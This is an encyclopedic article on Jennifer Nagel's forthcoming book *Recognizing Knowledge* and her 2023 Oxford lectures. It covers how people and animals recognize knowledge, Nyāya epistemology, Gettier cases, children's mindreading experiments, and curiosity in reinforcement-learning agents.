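# Jennifer Nagel's "Recognizing Knowledge: Intuitive and Reflective Epistemology"

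## The book, the lectures behind it, and the puzzle they address

*Recognizing Knowledge* is a forthcoming book by Jennifer Nagel, a professor of philosophy at the University of Toronto. It is a work of epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Judging by the lectures that share its title, the book is about people's ability to keep track of who knows what, which they seldom notice using. For example, someone who arrives late at a film asks a friend who saw the beginning what happened. In the lectures, Nagel asks where this ability comes from, why it works so smoothly, and why the same people become unsure whether anyone knows anything when they stop to think about knowledge.

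The book is not out yet. Nagel's CV of July 2026 lists it under work in progress, as forthcoming from Oxford University Press, and as of December 2026 there is no publisher's page, table of contents or review. Her CV of July 2018 already listed a manuscript in preparation called *Recognizing Knowledge: Intuitive and Reflective Epistemology*. She used that full title for her John Locke Lectures at Oxford in 2023, and *Recognizing Knowledge* for four lectures at Peking University in August 2025. The 2026 entry drops the subtitle, and it is unclear whether the printed book will carry it. The only book on Nagel's list of publications so far is *Knowledge: A Very Short Introduction* (2014), written for general readers.

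The Oxford lectures are therefore the main substitute for the book's text. The John Locke Lectures began in 1950 and rank among the most prestigious in philosophy. Earlier speakers include Nelson Goodman, Noam Chomsky and Martha Nussbaum, according to a University of Toronto notice of August 2023. The Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's page on the lectures offers a recording and a handout for each of Nagel's six. The handouts are a few pages of theses, quotations and references, so they outline the argument but leave much of the detail to the recordings. Nagel's papers fill some gaps. "Natural Curiosity" (2024) covers ground close to the second lecture, and "Seeking Safety in Knowledge" (2023) covers ground close to the fifth. These sources don't settle what the book will contain, since Nagel may have changed her mind in the more than three years since the lectures.

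3:16 AM's *Why Jennifer Nagel's Knowledge Is Relevant For Educational Thinking* applies the lectures to schools rather than reviewing the book. According to the article, teachers judge quickly, and usually sensibly, whether a pupil has understood something. Under pressure from assessment and audit, they then dwell on possible errors until they hesitate to say that the pupil knows it.

### The six lectures

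Nagel gave the lectures between 29 May and 14 June 2023, in this order:

1. *The strange divergence between intuitive and reflective knowledge attribution*: the puzzle itself, with evidence that knowledge is easy to recognize and evidence that it is not.
2. *Knowledge and surprise*: curiosity, in rats and octopuses as well as people, as a desire to gain knowledge, which creatures satisfy when events upset their expectations.
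3. *Mental state recognition among animals*: how apes, monkeys and crows keep track of what others see and know, and what they learn about the world by doing so.
4. *Distinctively human mindreading*: how people share attention on purpose, and come to map each other's knowledge much as a curious rat maps its surroundings.
5. *Knowledge possession and knowledge transmission*: learning to tell who knows, compared with learning to recognize faces.
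6. *Knowledge detection and the nature of knowledge*: how conversation depends on a sense of each speaker's "epistemic territory" (the matters on which others take that speaker at their word), and what it costs to think strategically about who knows.

### Is knowledge easily known?

Nagel opened the series by asking whether knowledge itself is easily known. The question could be about particular cases, such as whether people readily see that the bus driver knows the route and the tourist does not. It could also be about the general nature of knowledge, which philosophers try to define. Nagel finds strong cases for both "yes" and "no" on each reading. She takes this instability as a sign of "something strange in our natural capacity to detect knowledge", and proposes to study that capacity before studying knowledge.

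For Nagel, a knowledge attribution is a judgment, spoken or not, that someone knows or does not know something. Most attributions are epistemic intuitions, immediate judgments that people make without conscious reasoning. Such a judgment may rest on years of learning, even though the person making it cannot observe the steps behind it, so "intuition" here does not mean a hunch. A reflective judgment comes from deliberate thought, such as imagining how someone might have been mistaken. The title of the first lecture refers to the fact that intuition and reflection can lead to different verdicts about the same person.

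This matters beyond psychology because philosophers rely heavily on intuitions. They test a definition of knowledge by describing an imaginary case and asking whether the person in it knows. The Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's abstract for the series calls such judgments "raw data to epistemology" and describes the patterns in them as "often disturbingly paradoxical". A theory of knowledge based on faulty judgments would be faulty too, so it matters where the judgments come from.

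Psychologists would class this skill as mindreading, their term for detecting other people's mental states, such as what they see, want, know or believe. A child who hides a biscuit while her brother's back is turned is mindreading. Some of these states are factive, meaning that a person can be in them only towards truths. If a shop is shut, Maria can believe that it is open, but she cannot know, see or realize that it is open, or be aware that it is. Nagel's handout lists believing, suspecting, hoping and feeling sure as non-factive, so no amount of confidence is enough for knowledge. Nagel shares the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that knowing is the most general factive state.

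A true belief held for good reasons can still fall short of knowledge. Dharmottara, an eighth-century Buddhist philosopher, gave the example of a desert traveller who is looking for water and sees what looks like water shimmering in a hollow. It is a mirage, but when he reaches the spot he finds water there after all, hidden under a rock. He believed there was water there, he had a decent reason to believe it, and he was right. Nearly everyone says he didn't know it, because he was right by luck.

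Philosophers now call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, whose three-page 1963 paper, "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?", used similar examples to argue that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. Scholars disagree about which Sanskrit author first described such a case. Nagel counts these cases among the "easy" ones, because people in many cultures deny that the lucky believer knows, without any training in philosophy.

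### Sources that never err

Indian philosophers were arguing about mirages well before Dharmottara. The *Nyāya-sūtra*, the founding text of the Nyāya school, consists of 528 terse observations attributed to a thinker called Gautama. Their date is uncertain (Nagel suggests 150 to 200 CE, or perhaps much earlier), and teachers passed them down orally for centuries. Vātsyāyana, who wrote a commentary on them around 450, defined knowledge as "veridical cognition produced in the right way". The four right ways, or knowledge sources, in the sūtras are perception, inference, analogy and testimony.

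The Nyāya view is unusual in claiming that these sources never go wrong. Perception, in the sūtra's definition, arises from contact between a sense and its object and is "inerrant". Vātsyāyana uses a mirage to explain why the second condition is needed. In summer the sun's rays and the heat coming off the ground shimmer together and reach the eye of someone standing at a distance, who then thinks "water". The eye is in contact with something, so a definition that required only contact would count the mirage as perception. He likewise writes that where a train of thought has gone astray, "there has been no inference at all", only something that people mistake for one. Testimony is also defined so that it succeeds, since it must come from a trustworthy authority who knows the matter directly and wants to pass it on faithfully. Vācaspatimiśra, writing around 900, stated the doctrine without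 qualification in a passage that Nagel put at the head of her fifth handout. He wrote that what we learn from a knowledge source will never disagree with how its object really is, at any place or time or in any condition.

The definition also explains why the desert traveller did not know there was water. His thought about the water was true, but it was produced by a mirage, which is not one of the right ways of producing such a thought.

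The Nyāya philosophers count only successes as perception. They treat a mirage as an imitation of perceiving rather than a poor case of it, just as a forged banknote is not a real banknote of poor quality. English speakers use "see that" in much the same way. This view is about what perception is, and it doesn't imply that people can always recognize it. A traveller peering at a shimmer still can't tell whether he is perceiving water or being fooled by a mirage. Not every specialist reads the texts so strictly; Matthew Dasti and Stephen Phillips, whose translation Nagel uses, defended the factive reading in 2010 in a reply to the philosopher Jonardon Ganeri.

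A harder objection appears in the *Nyāya-sūtra* itself. If one needs knowledge sources to establish that something is a knowledge source, then one needs further sources to establish those, and so on without end. If a source needs no such support, it is hard to see why anything else should, and one might as well accept ordinary objects without reasons.

The sūtra's answer is that the sources "are established like the light of a lamp". Vātsyāyana explains that the light of a lamp helps someone see, say, a pot in a dark room, but the light can itself be seen, and one comes to know about it through another instance of perception. So the same item can be a means of knowing on one occasion and an object of knowledge on another, as a merchant can weigh goods on a scale and later test the scale. Perception can therefore be certified by further perception, without a higher source of knowledge.

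An objector could ask what supports the second act of seeing. The next sūtra's answer is that sometimes a further source is required and sometimes none is, and that "there is no fixed rule". Both parts of the objection assumed a fixed rule that either everything needs checking or nothing does. Without that rule, someone looking at the pot can look at the lamp if they wonder whether it is lit, but otherwise doesn't need to.

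This account explains how people can know things without first working through an infinite list of questions. It does not specify when a check is due, and a determined sceptic will always insist that one is due now.

### What people say about knowing

Vātsyāyana also argued, more plainly, that people commonly know about the sources of knowledge, as they show when they say "It is by perception that I know it" or "My knowledge is testimonial". They grasp the sources in individual instances, and technical definitions then describe what the instances have in common. This argument implies a "yes" to Nagel's opening question on both its readings. It rests on ordinary talk, which linguists and psychologists have since studied in some detail.

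Two-year-olds in different cultures use the verb "to know" often and competently, according to work by Paul Harris and colleagues (2017) that Nagel cites. Rachel Dudley and colleagues (2017) report that English-speaking children between the ages of two and five hear the verb 17 times in an average conversation and use it in one out of every 30 utterances.

The counts alone prove less than they seem to, because adults often say "you know" as filler and a toddler may say "I don't know" to get out of a question. The argument therefore depends on the finding that small children use the verb "competently", that is, where it fits. A review by Samuel Ronfard and colleagues (2018), which Nagel quotes to sum up this research, goes further and says that all children, whatever their culture and language, arrive at the same basic conception of knowledge before school age.

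Grammar provides a second body of evidence. According to the linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald, about a quarter of the world's languages require speakers to use grammatical markers, called evidentials, to show the source of what they claim. English does not, so a speaker can say "It rained last night" without indicating how she found out. Nagel's examples of languages with evidentials are Tibetan and Makah, an indigenous language of the Pacific coast of Washington State. Drawing on the linguist Margaret Speas, Nagel sorts evidentials into four main categories: inner sense (for hunger, moods or dizziness), perception, inference and testimony.

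The Nyāya list includes three of those four sources, but has analogy instead of inner sense. The overlap has some significance because nobody designed the grammars to express a theory of knowledge. According to 3:16 AM, speakers of other languages also mark their sources, but with ordinary words. English speakers, for example, use "apparently" and "I heard".

An evidential marks how a speaker claims to have got a piece of information. It doesn't show that the speaker knows it, since liars have to choose a marker too. But a language could hardly require this choice in claim after claim unless people found it easy to keep track of where their information came from. The evidence from grammar therefore supports the idea that people track sources easily, which is one part of attributing knowledge, more directly than it supports the accuracy of their judgments about who knows what.

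On the other side, Nagel cites experiments in which merely mentioning that clocks sometimes stop made people less willing to say that someone glancing at a working clock knows the time. She also cites experiments that found sceptical intuitions across cultures. She heads this part of the handout with a line from Aristotle comparing human reason, when faced with what is by nature most evident, to "the eyes of bats" in "the blaze of day".

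## Knowledge as a basic state of mind

After Gettier's paper, most philosophers still thought of knowledge as belief with additions, and looked for the missing addition. Suppose Janet put her phone in her handbag a minute ago. On the usual view, she knows it is there only if she believes it is, the belief is true, she has good grounds for it, and some further condition rules out luck. The belief is in Janet's mind but the phone is not, so her knowledge is only partly mental. Nagel (2013), in *Knowledge as a Mental State*, compares this with homicide. A deliberate killing requires an intention, which is mental, but also a death, so we don't call it a mental event.

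Timothy Williamson rejected this picture in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the founding book of knowledge-first epistemology. He holds that knowledge is a state of mind in its own right, and that philosophers should use it to explain other things instead of trying to define it. In *Where Did It Come From?* (2022), Williamson recalls that the search for definitions depressed him even as a student. Each proposed definition would meet a counterexample and be replaced by a more complicated one. If people carried such definitions in their heads, he argues, they could hardly use the word "know". When he presented his view in New Mexico in 1994, one philosopher said, "If I thought you were right, I would give up philosophy!" A professor of English seemed to wonder why anyone needed a paper to show that knowing is a mental state.

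Williamson agrees that whoever knows something also believes it, but he denies that the belief is an ingredient of the knowledge. Nagel illustrates the difference with primates. Any member of a primate's own species must be a mammal, yet many primates recognize their own kind without having a concept of mammals. Likewise, knowing could guarantee believing even if people recognize knowledge without first recognizing belief. Williamson explains belief in terms of knowledge, saying that to believe something is roughly to treat it as if one knew it.

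Williamson describes knowing as the most general factive mental state. Someone who sees, remembers or regrets that it rained is in a factive state and, he holds, therefore knows that it rained. Seeing and remembering are particular ways of knowing. Some philosophers doubt that factive emotions require knowledge; Nagel and Wright (2017), in *The Psychology of Epistemic Judgement*, mention Jeremy Fantl's doubts about "is happy that". The desert traveller, for example, might seem to be happy that there is water in the hollow. There is water there, but he doesn't know it. A defender of Williamson would have to say that the traveller is happy only because he thinks there is water.

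Williamson puts knowledge first because other notions turn out to depend on it. Lacking a definition isn't enough to make a notion important, and he expects that "cause" and "mean" lack one too. One notion that depends on knowledge is telling things apart. To discriminate two rods by length is to come to know that their lengths differ. Two rods x and y are therefore indiscriminable when, for all one knows, their lengths are the same, which Williamson writes as ◊[l(x) = l(y)]. Rods of equal length are always indiscriminable in this sense, because a truth can't conflict with anything one knows. The definition fails if rational belief replaces knowledge. Someone with a misleading ruler could rationally believe that two equal rods differ, and would then count as having told them apart.

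Critics find it strange to call a state mental if it can change while nothing changes in the person. In April 1865 a well-informed American knew that Abraham Lincoln was president. When Lincoln died she stopped knowing it, although the news had not reached her and she would have gone on acting as before. P. D. Magnus and Jonathan Cohen object that her belief, which hasn't changed, must be what really explains her actions.

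### Nagel's argument from mindreading

Psychologists who study mindreading routinely list knowledge among the mental states, while most philosophers leave it out. Nagel argues in five steps that the psychologists are right:

1. Philosophers and psychologists mean much the same by "mental state" and "knowledge". Both use mental states to explain what people do, and both give perception, memory, sound inference and testimony as standard sources of knowledge.
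2. If people recognized knowledge by first identifying a belief and then judging it true, nobody could recognize knowledge before being able to recognize belief.
3. Children can tell knowledge from ignorance before they can attribute false beliefs, and apes can do so without ever attributing false beliefs.
4. People therefore don't assemble knowledge out of belief when they read minds. They treat it as a single state that explains action, and as a simpler one than belief.
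5. Mindreading of this kind predicts and explains behaviour well. Anyone who generally trusts it has reason to accept that knowledge really is a mental state.

Nagel's explanation of why knowledge is simpler starts from its factivity. If Sally knows where a ball is, then the ball is there, and an observer needs only one picture of the world. If Sally is mistaken, the observer needs a second picture that conflicts with the first, and many such pictures are possible. Suppose Sally sees the ball in a round box and leaves, and Andrew then moves it to a square one. As the psychologist Ian Apperly points out, Sally might guess Andrew has moved it, or think it has teleported. People ignore these possibilities and say she will look in the round box. According to Nagel, they do so because Sally would know the ball was there if nothing unusual had happened. Nagel similarly writes in a blog post, *Factive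 verbs and factive mental states*, that the person fooled in such a story starts out knowing where the ball is and goes on thinking it is there.

People also judge that others know things that they themselves don't. In an example from Nagel and Wright, someone judges that a tall man knows what is on the far side of a wall. She can't be comparing his belief with the facts, because she doesn't know that there is a goat there. A defender of the belief-first view could reply that she is only judging him to be reliable, so the example isn't decisive.

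Nagel follows Williamson in describing knowledge as the most general factive state and belief as a weakened form of it. She also discusses his argument that knowledge explains some actions better than true belief does. A burglar who knows there is a gem in the house will keep searching. A burglar who believes it only because someone falsely told him it was under the bed will probably give up after looking there, even if the gem is in the kitchen. Critics reply that stubbornness would explain a long search just as well. Nagel grants that it is not obvious which side explains such cases better, and turns to psychology.

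Nagel's main addition is the psychological evidence. Williamson mentioned in 2000 that the order in which children acquire the two concepts might be relevant, but did not elaborate. She also develops a reply to the Lincoln problem that he had only noted as possible. People feel that a moving ball carries a push inside it, although their predictions of its path take gravity into account. Similarly, they may feel that knowledge is inside a person even though they detect it from the person's relation to her surroundings. If so, the feeling that mental states must be internal is poor evidence that they are.

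### What animals keep track of

In her third Oxford lecture, Nagel distinguishes two uses of mindreading. An animal can use it to predict what another animal will do, which she calls agent-focused mindreading, or to learn about the world from that animal, which she calls world-focused mindreading. For example, it can find food where a better-placed animal is looking.

Both uses often begin with following another animal's gaze, which species do about as well as their surroundings require. The northern bald ibis, a bird of open cliffs, follows gaze into the distance but not around barriers. Ravens live in dense forests and understand barriers by the age of six months. They also hide food and raid each other's stores. Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues (2016) found that ravens that had spied through a peephole later worked out that other birds could see them through it. Scrub jays tend to move worms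 that another bird watched them hide, and ravens remember which bird was watching.

Early tests on chimpanzees were discouraging, because the animals begged from trainers with buckets over their heads as readily as from trainers who could see them. Brian Hare and colleagues (2001) instead had chimpanzees compete for food. They hid food in view of a low-ranking chimpanzee, sometimes while a dominant one was also watching, and then released both, giving the low-ranking animal a short head start. It was more likely to go for the food when the dominant had not seen where it was. It also stopped avoiding the food if the researchers replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had not, so it was not treating the food itself as dangerous.

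Apes do much worse with false belief. If food is moved while a competitor is away, apes do not seem to anticipate that the competitor will return to the old place, even when anticipating this would help them. Nagel said in 2023 that there was no robust evidence of any nonhuman animal passing a false-belief test. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues had reported a positive result for apes in 2016, but according to Nagel the last author, Michael Tomasello, has since disavowed it.

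Nagel borrows a reply from Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers to the sceptic who could say that chimpanzees don't read minds and only follow a learned rule, such as that dominants go for food that was recently in their line of sight. An equally simple rule, that a competitor who was away when the food moved will go to the old place, would be enough to pass the false-belief test. If apes relied on rules, it is hard to see why they would learn the first but not the second. The animals also don't simply assume that others share their own view. Pierre Jacob notes in *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* that monkeys can separate another's ignorance from their own knowledge.

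The dominant chimpanzee that watched has both knowledge and a true belief, so Hare's experiment can't show which of the two the other animal detects. Daniel Horschler, Laurie Santos and Evan MacLean (2019) came closer to separating them. Monkeys watched a person who had seen where a lemon was. Then either the lemon or its box moved out of the person's sight, but either way the lemon ended up where the person would expect it. The monkeys still expected the person to reach to the right place if only the box had moved, but not if the lemon had moved.

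Nagel treats the moved lemon as a Gettier case, in which the person is right about the lemon's location only by luck and no longer knows where it is. On her account, the monkeys register this loss of knowledge but can't attribute beliefs, so they make no prediction about where the person will reach. The experimenters assume that the person still knows, so they count the monkeys' response as a failure to track knowledge. They conclude that monkeys represent only an "awareness relation", an on/off link between a person and a piece of information that breaks when an object moves unseen. Both accounts fit the data, so the experiment doesn't rule out this cruder relation. Nagel's account describes the person better if one accepts the usual verdict that people in Gettier cases lack knowledge.

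### Children and the refilled sweet packet

Nagel reports an experiment by Hogrefe, Wimmer and Perner (1986) in which pairs of children looked at a box of dominoes. One child left, and the other saw the dominoes swapped for something new. The experimenters then asked the child who had stayed whether the absent child knew what was in the box now, and what the absent child would say was in it.

| Age | Correct about whether the absent child knows | Correct about what the absent child will say |
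|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 6% |
| 4 | 81% | 44% |
| 5 | 88% | 76% |

The questions were not equally hard, since a child who guessed whether the absent child knew would be right about half the time. The three-year-olds did worse than that because young children tend to credit others with too much knowledge. But false belief remains difficult even when children only have to choose between two pictures, and a large review by Henry Wellman and David Liu (2004) also found that tests of knowledge and ignorance are easier than tests of false belief. In her fourth lecture, Nagel says that children usually pass knowledge tests between the ages of three and four, and false-belief tests about a year later. Children also talk more about knowing than about thinking. In over 200,000 utterances by English-speaking children up to the age of six, Karen Bartsch and Wellman found that "know" was the main verb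 in 70% of claims about what people know or think, and "think" in 26%.

William Fabricius and colleagues (2010) tested whether children could attribute a true belief. They showed children a packet of M&M's that turned out to contain a pencil, then replaced the pencil with M&M's while the child watched. The child had to say whether Elmo, who was waiting outside and had not looked in the packet, would think it held M&M's or a pencil. The right answer is M&M's, because Elmo will judge by the packet's appearance. Nagel treats this as another Gettier case.

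Over 80% of the youngest children, aged about three and a half, answered correctly. By four and a half, children did worse than chance, and they recovered fully only at six and a half. The reasons children gave help to explain the dip. The youngest said things like "There's M&Ms inside", describing the packet rather than Elmo's mind. The oldest mentioned what was written on the packet. Those in between said that Elmo hadn't seen the M&Ms go in, or that he didn't know and would have to guess.

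On Nagel's reading, the middle group recognized Elmo's ignorance but could not yet work out what he would believe. That alone would have them guessing, and right about half the time. To score below chance, they must also have tended to assume that people who don't know will get things wrong. Ted Ruffman (1996), whom Nagel cites in her 2013 paper, found that children pass through a stage of attributing false beliefs to people who are merely ignorant. Assuming that ignorant people are wrong would also let a child pass an ordinary false-belief test, where the ignorant person really is wrong. Some children who pass at four or five may therefore not yet understand belief, and children may come to understand it more than a year after they understand knowledge.

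Alan Leslie and colleagues (2004) instead hold that children reason about beliefs from an early age but assume by default that other people's beliefs are true, because everyday beliefs usually are. On this account, three-year-olds fail the false-belief test because they can't yet override the default. This works well for three-year-olds, but children of four and a half give the wrong answer about Elmo even though the default would give them the right one. Leslie could reply that these older children have learned to override the default and now do it too often. That would fit the children's reasons, but they seem to override it because they judge that Elmo doesn't know, so they would still be using a judgment about knowledge to work out what he believes.

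Evidence from infants complicates the view that children recognize knowledge before belief. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that infants seem to register false beliefs long before they can answer questions about them. Butterfill (2013), in *What Does Knowledge Explain?*, accuses Nagel of using the developmental evidence selectively. He grants that knowledge may be a mental state, but denies that recognizing belief has to depend on a concept of knowledge. Nagel suggests that belief may be harder to recognize than knowledge only in explicit judgments. She also cites later work that casts doubt on methods used in the infant studies.

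### Does knowledge come before belief?

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a debate on this question in 2021. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues argued that knowledge is easier to recognize than belief. They attributed four features to knowledge: only truths can be known, knowledge is more than true belief, others can know things that one doesn't, and knowledge is not tied to a particular sense.

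In *The distinctive character of knowledge*, her comment on the article, Nagel (2020) agreed that knowledge is easier to recognize but found that this list did not explain why. Others can also have true beliefs that one lacks, and belief, like knowledge, is not tied to a particular sense. Saying that knowledge is more than true belief doesn't help an observer to spot it, because someone who knows that a toy is in a drawer and someone who merely has a true belief that it is there will reach for the same drawer. Some researchers even label a test condition "true belief" and then describe the person in it as knowing.

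Nagel proposes that knowledge is a type of state that can link people only to truths. Suppose a cage contains a hidden zebra and a donkey painted to look like one. A visitor who sees only the donkey will say that there is a zebra in the cage, and will be right. But she only believes it, and she could believe it even if there were no zebra, so an onlooker who recognizes her belief can't conclude from it that there is one. If he recognizes that someone knows there is a zebra, he can conclude this at once. To detect a true belief, he must work out what the person thinks and separately find out whether it is true. This explains why it would be useful to track knowledge early, although lucky true beliefs are rare, and failing to distinguish them from knowledge would seldom harm an animal.

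Phillips and colleagues also suggested that people can know things without believing them. In Colin Radford's 1966 example, a student hesitantly gives 1603 as the year of Elizabeth I's death and feels that he is guessing, although he once learned the date. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel (2013) tested five similar cases and found people more willing to say that someone knew something than that they believed it. Nagel keeps the standard view that knowing something requires believing it. She suggests that because knowledge is easier to detect than belief, people attribute knowledge but not belief in some borderline cases. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer (2013) give her some support, since most of their participants did attribute belief when the question made clear that "belief" could mean stored information.

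Foster (2026), in *The Pluralistic Evolution of Factive Mindreading*, disputes how general animals' ability to track knowledge is. Foster argues that evolution solves particular problems, and that a general ability would be like "getting the entire toolbox when all you need is a hammer". Scrub jays need to track whether a thief knows where their food is, but there is no evidence that they track whether another bird understands why something happens. Ring-tailed lemurs exploit what others see but not what they hear, whereas studies of monkeys and apes have found sensitivity to both. These examples fit Nagel's remark in the third lecture that animals become as smart as their environments require. They fit less well with the claim that animals have the same broad notion of knowledge as people, and they don't explain why the human ability is so broad.

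### From the idea of knowledge to knowledge itself

In a reply to Nagel's 2013 paper, Patrick Rysiew questioned whether the way people think of knowledge shows what knowledge is. People can have a simple idea of something complex. Small children recognize water long before they learn that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Knowledge could likewise consist of belief and other conditions even if nobody thinks of it that way.

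Nagel raises this worry herself at the end of the paper. She answers that a good theory predicts and explains, and that judgments about what people know do both more simply than judgments about belief. Thinking of more ways Janet might have lost her phone doesn't help anyone predict what she will do. Talking only about her beliefs is no safer, since people infer these from what someone in her position would ordinarily know.

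This is a good reason to think that judgments about knowledge pick out something real that helps to explain behaviour, but a weaker reason to think that this thing has no parts. Nagel's own comparison with the moving ball shows the difficulty, because people predict the ball's path quite well while wrongly feeling that it carries a push inside it. Bricker, in *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)*, relies on a principle for inferring what knowledge is from how the brain treats it, and concludes that the composite view is "almost certainly mistaken". Without such a principle, the studies of animals and children support Nagel's account of how people recognize knowledge much more strongly than they support Williamson's account of what it is.

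## How knowledge is gained and how it is recognized in others

The tests on animals and children suggest that they can tell who knows something, but don't explain how anyone comes to know things or how an observer learns to recognize knowledge. Nagel takes up both questions in her second, fourth and fifth Oxford lectures. She argues that animals gain knowledge by correcting wrong expectations, and that curiosity speeds this up. People are also curious about one another, so they use conversation to find out what others know. They learn to recognize knowledge much as they learn to recognize faces.

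### Learning by correcting errors

Nagel takes her model of learning from reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, or "agent", learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Reward is a number the agent receives, like points in a game. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The value of an action is the average total reward it leads to in the long run if the agent then follows its policy. A chess move that earns no immediate reward can still have a high value because it allows checkmate two moves later.

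The agent has to estimate these values, and it learns when an estimate turns out to be wrong. In the simplest version, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (actual reward − old estimate),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a rat expects eight pellets at the end of a tunnel but always finds two, and *a* is ½. Its estimate falls to 5 after one visit, 3.5 after two and 2.75 after three. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. It shrinks as the estimate approaches the truth, and at 2 nothing pushes the estimate any further.

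Nagel thinks that states that settle in this way can be factive. Her example, in the draft of *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023), is AlphaZero, a 2018 program that learned chess by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Early in training, a program like this may rate a move highly because the move happened to beat a weak opponent. The rating drops once opponents find better answers. After millions of games, AlphaZero ranks a move first because it is the best move in the current position and in the similar positions that the program groups with it. Nagel calls this ranking factive because its truth explains why it has lasted, and mental because it guides the choice of move. She concludes that trained agents gain knowledge, although AlphaZero doesn't know the best move in every position.

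Nagel adds that readers who think only living things have minds can treat such programs as models of knowing. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues (2017) deny that the programs learn anything, arguing that knowledge requires an explicit justification, which the programs can't give. Following Cameron Buckner, she replies that by this standard children don't learn to walk, talk or recognize objects either.

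A harder problem is that agents correct their estimates through reward, which does not always depend on truth. An animal that treats every snake as venomous is wrong about most of them, but it keeps its distance and never finds out. Overestimates tend to be corrected because the agent keeps choosing the option and finds it worse than expected. To correct an underestimate, the agent has to try something that looks bad, which is why programs make occasional random moves. Animals can't safely do that with snakes, so the false estimate may last as long as a true one. Nagel accepts that an agent's picture of the world can include misconceptions, especially early on, and describes knowledge as the "natural endpoint" of learning. The snake example suggests that some learning never reaches that endpoint. It means that lasting is not enough to make a state knowledge, though it doesn't refute her claim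 that many states last because they are true.

Agents can learn in two ways. In model-free learning, they store which action brings a reward in each situation, as people do when they drive home without thinking. In model-based learning, they learn how the environment works and plan with that model, so a driver who hears that her exit is closed can work out a route she has never taken. Rats and people do both. According to Nagel, model-free agents can know what to do, and model-based agents can also know what is the case.

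### A taste for surprise

AlphaZero learned chess without curiosity, so it is not obvious why animals need to be curious, but many clearly are. Rats that have gone without food for a day will explore fresh bedding before they eat. Rhesus monkeys give up juice to find out early how a gamble has turned out, even though they can't use the information. They give up more when the odds are closer to even.

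Curious agents seek more than information; they seek patterns they can learn. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2010) described an agent in front of a television showing white noise. The picture is full of information in the engineer's sense, since nobody can predict one dot from the others. But it contains no pattern to learn, so a curious agent should find it as boring as a dark room, whose only pattern it learns at once.

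Nagel proposes that surprise itself works as a reward. The noise is unpredictable but not surprising, because viewers have no particular expectations about the next picture. People who know a little about something do have expectations, which can turn out to be wrong. This fits the finding of Min Jeong Kang and colleagues (2009) that people are usually most curious about a trivia question when they are about half sure of the answer.

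Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan (2016) tested how far people will go to settle something trivial. They left each participant for four minutes with a box of pens, some of which gave a mildly painful shock when clicked. Ten pens had red stickers and always gave a shock, ten had green stickers and never did, and ten had yellow stickers and might or might not. Participants clicked an average of 4.16 yellow pens, 1.69 green ones and 1.03 red ones, though individuals varied a lot. People who only wanted to pass the time could have clicked the green pens without any risk.

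Nagel addresses why people don't flip coins all day if uncertainty is so attractive. She answers that the participant learns something from a click, unlike from a coin toss, about an object that will still be there afterwards. A participant who has classed a pen as a dud now has an expectation about it, which may fail later and provide another surprise.

Curiosity is most useful where other rewards are rare. A chess game averages about 40 moves a side, so AlphaZero soon receives feedback on its play. An animal may need a long chain of actions to get a meal, and is unlikely to complete it by chance. Nagel compares this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game set in a labyrinth of 99 rooms. By one estimate, random play reaches the first reward once in 500,000 attempts. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, had not scored a point after a million rounds of training, while an average person scores about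 4,700. Programs that received a reward for surprise explored large mazes much better. They could still get stuck if they controlled a source of random events, such as a television that switched to an unpredictable channel whenever they acted.

The main AI systems that Nagel discusses date from 2014 to 2020, and the field has changed since then. According to the abstract of *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency* (2026), the most advanced systems are now "large reasoning models", which write out long chains of text before answering. Developers first train these models to predict text, so many of the errors the models correct are about what people write and only indirectly about the world. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, often on tasks with checkable answers, which is closer to how AlphaZero was trained. Nagel's points about AlphaZero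 may therefore apply to only some of what these models learn.

### Carruthers's rival account

The philosopher Peter Carruthers agrees that many animals, including bees, are curious. But he thinks that wanting something requires some concept of it, and that bees have no concept of knowledge. On his view, curiosity is directed at a question. A lost bee is in a state whose content is *where the hive is*, and this state makes it search. In 2018 he compared curiosity with fear, which makes animals run to safety without thinking about safety.

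By 2023 he had added an internal signal that means roughly "not known". Suppose a cat sees a mechanical toy that looks a little like a mouse and a little like a ball. The cat is inclined both to pounce on it and to pat it, but neither impulse is strong enough to override the other, so it investigates instead. Its wavering signals that the toy is unknown, and it feels good when the wavering ends. None of this requires the cat to reflect on its own mind.

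Nagel objects that the wavering could just as well end in a false belief. Carruthers sometimes says that curiosity aims at knowing the answer and sometimes that it aims at a belief that answers the question. If belief is enough, it is hard to see what animals gain from curiosity, since being decisive and wrong is often worse than hesitating. She also thinks he makes curiosity too passive. Rats search their bedding before anything in it has surprised them, and a person can grow more curious about a sealed envelope each day although it looks the same. Carruthers adds that curious creatures must see their ignorance as relevant to their goals, interests or values. Nagel questions this by asking whether the person clicking yellow pens has a special interest in pens.

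The two accounts are closer than this makes them sound. On Nagel's account, animals don't think about knowledge either. They respond to surprise, and she grants that an illusion could surprise them and leave them with a false belief. She compares curiosity with thirst, which exists to keep the body's fluids in balance, although the brain measures the concentration of ions. Carruthers could say the same about his "not known" signal. He could also reply, as Nagel points out, that evolution has already made investigating things a good way to get them right. The accounts differ on what animals will explore, and the evidence from the pens and the bedding favours Nagel's.

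### Mapping what other people know

In her fourth lecture, Nagel traces people's interest in what others know back to infancy. Eight-month-old babies look where an adult's head turns, even if the adult's eyes are closed. Rechele Brooks and Andrew Meltzoff (2005) found that by ten months they do so only if the eyes are open. Between 10 and 14 months, babies across cultures begin to point things out, looking back and forth between the object and the adult.

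Chimpanzees follow gaze but don't point things out to each other. They can track which rival has seen the food, but they fail to distinguish helpers who know where it is from helpers who don't. Nagel borrows Michael Tomasello's explanation that competitors try to hide what they know, whereas people who cooperate want their partners to read their minds and help them do so. The whites of human eyes, for instance, let others see from a distance where someone is looking.

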